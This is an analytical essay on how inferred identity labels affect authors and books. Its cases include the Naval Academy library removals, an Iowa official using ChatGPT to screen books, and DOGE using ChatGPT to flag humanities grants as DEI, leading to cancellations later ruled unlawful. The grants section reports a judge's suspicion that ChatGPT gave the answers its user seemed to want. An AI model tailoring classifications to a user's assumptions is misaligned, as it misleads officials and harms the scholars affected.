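People usually have to know about a label before they can respond to it. A living novelist named Larsen who never learns that a surname table has labelled her white can neither accept nor resist the label. John Cheney-Lippold's *We Are Data* (2017) is about hidden labels like this. Cheney-Lippold's earlier article, *A New Algorithmic Identity* (2011), describes how marketing companies infer web users' gender. A company records someone who visits sites with mostly male audiences as "male", and may change the record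 to "female" after the person visits other sites.

Cheney-Lippold puts "male" in quotation marks when the label is inferred from browsing, because it then means that a person's browsing resembles that of others in the category, which is not what the word means in conversation. If the others change their habits, the category's meaning changes too, and someone's label may switch from one gender to the other without that person doing anything differently.

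Some software used on authors does work this way. When So and Roland's program classified *Giovanni's Room* as a white author's novel, "white" meant a pattern of word use. BIRDiE uses a voter's party registration as evidence of race. But So and Roland reread the novel, and BIRDiE's designers wanted to estimate averages, so neither case shows anyone treating an author differently because of a computed identity.

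Cheney-Lippold's account seems to fit readers more closely, since their purchases and loans leave records. But even with readers, software can treat people differently without labelling them. Many of the recommendation programs that Ekstrand and Kluver tested reproduced readers' habits in their recommendations without any data on the readers' identities.

### Labels that affect people's prospects

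The sociologist Max Weber used "class situation" for the life chances that people share because of their position in the market. In *Classification Situations* (2013), the sociologists Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy introduced "classification situation" for the chances people share because a scoring system has put them in the same group. Their main example is the American credit score. Lenders once turned poor customers away, but scores let them lend to many more people on different terms. People with low scores pay more for the same loan, which makes it harder to repay and so harder to raise the score. In *The Ordinal Society* (2024), Fourcade and Healy extend the argument to many other kinds of ranking.

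Editors check sales figures before they offer an advance, but there is less evidence that identity labels affect such decisions. So and Sinykin found that large publishers brought out more novels by nonwhite authors after 2019, but the increase doesn't show that a stored label helped anyone get a contract. LibraryIQ uses labels more directly, to list diverse "weeding candidates", which are books a library might remove. But libraries remove unpopular books of every kind, so it is unclear how much difference the label makes.

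The best evidence that a label can cost a writer money comes from grants that the US government cancelled in 2025.

### Audits as a defence

Walsh and colleagues report that libraries have used diversity audits to argue that their collections are not skewed toward a progressive agenda and to resist attempts at censorship. Baker County's library, for example, could tell a critic that its share of labelled items was close to the average. Because the figure came from an outside company, it would look more neutral than a librarian's opinion.

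A critic could just as easily quote the same report's figure for Baker County's teen books, which was well above the average. A library that defends itself by saying its share is average also partly concedes that an above-average share would need an excuse.

Labels also help show whose books are being banned in schools. Rodick's *Representational Balance in Books*, a guide meant partly to help librarians defend their choices, cites the free-speech group PEN America's count of nearly 12,000 book bans in American public schools in 2025–26, the most since the group began counting in 2021. The bans fell disproportionately on authors of color and LGBTQ authors, which nobody could have found without labelling the authors. Common Dreams' *Led by Florida and Texas, US Book Bans Surge to Record 12,000* (2026), a news report on the count, adds that AI tools are making the problem worse.

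### Keyword searches at the US Naval Academy

In late March 2025 the office of US defence secretary Pete Hegseth told the Naval Academy to remove library books that promote diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), according to *Naval Academy removes nearly 400 books from library in new DEI purge* (Baldor, 2025). Officials searched the library's catalogue by keyword and picked out about 900 books. The Navy said officials then closely examined that list and removed nearly 400 books to comply with the president's executive orders (Newsday, 2025). BibSite's *List of Removed Books from Nimitz Library* (2025) records 381 titles and links the removal to an order about teaching in schools, although the academy is a college.

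Most of the books discussed race or gender. They included histories of racism and of the Ku Klux Klan, which suggests that neither the search nor the officials reliably distinguished books about a subject from books promoting a cause. Locus' *381 Books Removed from Naval Academy Library* (2025) found several works of science fiction and fantasy on the list, including Becky Chambers's *A Psalm for the Wild-Built*, a novella about a tea-serving monk who befriends a robot. The monk is non-binary, which is probably why officials noticed the book.

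Catalogue records consist largely of titles and subject headings, so a heading that helps a student find novels about transgender people also helps an official find them, and cataloguers cannot make it work only for the student.

In May 2025 nearly all the books went back on the shelves, after a new review using standard Pentagon search terms found only about 20 to set aside (Martinez, 2025, *Navy reverses course on DEI book ban after Pentagon review*). *Naval Academy Retreats on Library Books Removal* (Shelf Awareness, 2025) reports that the new terms were more specific than the earlier guidance, and that some of the 20 had not been on the first list. More than nine in ten of the original books stopped counting as DEI because the search terms had changed, though their contents were the same.

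The American Historical Association objected that removing careful research does not remove the facts, and would leave the military "unprepared to face their legacies and our future" (*Military Libraries, Censorship, and History*, 2025). Thirteen organisations signed the statement.

### A chatbot in Iowa

An earlier case in Iowa, sometimes mentioned alongside the Navy's, did not involve identity labels. In 2023 a new state law required schools to remove books that describe sex acts. An administrator asked ChatGPT whether each of 50 commonly assigned books did so, and removed 19 from students' access based on its answers, according to Schroeder and Winters in *AI Harm Report*. The administrator, Bridgette Exman of the Mason City schools, said at the time that the district had to obey the law and that reading every book was not feasible.

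Schroeder and Winters reply that judging context and artistic merit takes a person, and that a chatbot makes a bad policy easier to carry out. Patel (2023), in *Using AI to Comply With Book Bans Makes Those Laws More Dangerous*, likewise thinks that such tools flag too many books. Both points are fair, but the law's only test was whether a book describes a sex act, so a careful human reader applying it would also have removed many of the 19. The 19 included Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which has scenes of rape under slavery. A test that does not mention race can therefore still lead to the removal of some of the best-known books about it.

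A chatbot's answer also depends on how the question is worded. Stroshane (2026), in *Debunking the Use of AI to Censor Library Collections*, suggests asking a chatbot for the educational merits of a challenged book, such as George M. Johnson's memoir *All Boys Aren't Blue*, instead of using a prompt based on the would-be censors' assumptions. If a chatbot will make either case on request, its answers are poor evidence for both sides.

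### Grants labelled "DEI"

The fullest public record of identity sorting by chatbot comes from a lawsuit. In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that supports scholars, writers and museums. In May 2026 a federal judge, Colleen McMahon, ruled the cancellations unlawful. The opinion, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), describes how officials chose which grants to cancel.

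Two young men did most of the choosing, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House cost-cutting team. Neither had worked in the humanities or in government before. Their process had several stages:

1. Staff at the NEH rated each grant's connection to DEI and related themes as low, medium, high or not applicable.
2. Fox searched the grant descriptions for words on a list labelled "Detection Codes". It included "Tribal", "Immigrants", "Gay" and "Melting Pot".
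3. Fox gave ChatGPT the short descriptions of grants that the staff had rated "not applicable", and asked of each, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and take up fewer than 120 characters.
4. Fox pasted the answers into the spreadsheets from which DOGE drew its list of grants to cancel.

Fox did not define DEI for the chatbot, and neither man read the grant applications. ACLS (2026), the scholarly association that brought one of the two lawsuits, reports that 1,162 descriptions were submitted. The words "at all" set a far lower threshold than the one-fifth rule for subject headings.

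Many of the results were absurd. ChatGPT answered yes for a whaling museum that wanted an "inclusive" exhibition, an edition of ancient Roman laws, and recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. McMahon suspects that it gave the reasons the user seemed to want. That may be part of the explanation, but ChatGPT didn't always answer yes. It answered no for a reading group for veterans in West Texas, though it answered yes for a discussion series about Chinese American veterans.

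More accurate software would have removed the absurd results, but probably not the worst ones. The documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which a white mob killed Black people in Louisiana in 1873, is about Black history. When asked why that made it DEI, Fox answered, "It's focused on a singular race." The grant would have been cancelled even with more accurate labelling, because the harm came from how the label was used.

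The groups without a code fared better. The roughly 40 grants that DOGE spared included projects on a German philosopher, an Italian composer and Victorian poets. These subjects also have a nationality or an ethnicity, but nobody had labeled them by it. Ingram's audit similarly puts most of a library's books under "Other Items".

The government's lawyers argued that the cancellations followed the president's orders to stop funding DEI and "gender ideology", and that they rewarded merit, ended preferential treatment and reduced waste. They also said that any bias in the sorting came from ChatGPT. Cavanaugh testified that agency heads made the final decisions, according to ABC News (2026), and conceded that the cuts had not reduced the federal deficit.

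Judge McMahon found that officials had cut off funding for 1,057 grants because they thought the grants related to DEI, and that this violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection. Congress had also told the NEH to pay particular regard to underrepresented scholars. McMahon accepted that a new administration may choose which kinds of project to fund in future. McMahon also held that an official who adopts classifications from a chatbot such as ChatGPT makes them the government's own.

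William Goldstein lost the last $10,000 of a $60,000 grant for a biography of the AIDS activist Larry Kramer. Nicole Jenkins lost all of a $60,000 grant for a book on Black women's experiences, after she had arranged a year's leave from Howard University. These cases are close to what Fourcade and Healy describe, but the labels were applied to projects instead of people, and the losses came from a single government action rather than a market that scores everyone continually.

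It may also start one of Hacking's loops. Words such as "inclusive" and "underrepresented" once helped applicants because they matched what Congress had asked for. Applicants who have seen others lose grants over the same words now have strong reason to avoid them. If they do, a later search for those words would find fewer projects, even if scholars kept studying the same subjects. The lawsuit offers no evidence on whether this has happened.

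### Correcting a label

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the European Union the right to correct personal data about them. The leading case on identity is *Deldits*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union summarises in *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025). Hungary granted an Iranian man asylum in 2014 on the basis of his transgender identity, but its asylum register recorded him as female. When he asked for a correction in 2022, officials refused because he had not proved that he had undergone surgery.

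The court ruled that authorities must correct wrong gender data, even if their country's law has no procedure for recognising trans people. Officials may ask for reasonable evidence, such as a medical certificate, but never for proof of surgery. Whether an entry is accurate depends on the purpose of the record. The court indicated that if a register exists to identify people, the relevant gender would seem to be the one the person lives in.

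The test gives a lot of power to whoever defines the purpose. Szabó (2026), in *Clash between gender data vs Hungarian personal data register*, describes a later case in which a trans woman asked for a correction in Hungary's main population register. The country's supreme court refused, reasoning that the register copies its "sex" entry from the birth registry, which records sex at birth, so the entry was accurate as a record of that. Szabó, who advised the woman's lawyer, replies that officials use the register to identify people in the present, and that an entry that doesn't match how she lives makes this harder. The woman's side planned to go to Hungary's constitutional court.

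Someone who infers labels could make the Hungarian court's argument too. Suppose a company lists a living Black novelist named Larsen as white. The company might say that the entry records only what her surname suggests, and on that reading the entry is correct. Her case would be much stronger if a catalogue displayed the entry as her race.

But she would first have to find out about the label. The GDPR lets people ask an organisation what data it holds about them, and organisations that got the data elsewhere usually have to tell them. Researchers are exempt if telling everyone would take disproportionate effort, which it often would with a million authors, so she would have to guess which company or university to ask. In the United States, the people whose grants the NEH cancelled faced a similar obstacle. They were told by letter that the grants no longer served the agency's "needs and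 priorities", with no mention of DEI or ChatGPT. The government first gave the court only 27 documents, and ChatGPT's role became known after McMahon ordered the government to produce more.

Proving a label wrong usually means revealing the right one. A gay writer whom a database lists as straight would have to come out to correct it. Deleting the label avoids this. The GDPR restricts the processing of data on race and sexual orientation more tightly than most other data. Not collecting the label is simpler than deleting it. In January 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that rail passengers need not disclose their gender identity to buy a ticket, as Agence Europe's *A customer’s gender identity is not necessary for purchase* reports. Library cataloguers reached a similar conclusion about authors.

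Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), argue that European law protects people least against what organisations infer about them. They propose requiring companies to justify high-risk inferences before using them, so that the burden no longer falls on people who may not know a label exists. A company that guessed authors' race from surnames would then have to publish error rates like those Lockhart, King and Munsch measured. The proposal would help with misclassification, but a company could easily meet it with accurate labels that still leave out most of the person.

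Under the GDPR, people can ask an organisation to complete data that are incomplete for its purpose, including by adding a statement of their own. A living novelist with parents like Larsen's could ask the organisation behind a catalogue that labels her Black to add that her mother was Danish. The organisation might answer that one word is enough for its purpose. The right would not apply to Larsen herself, because the GDPR does not cover the dead.
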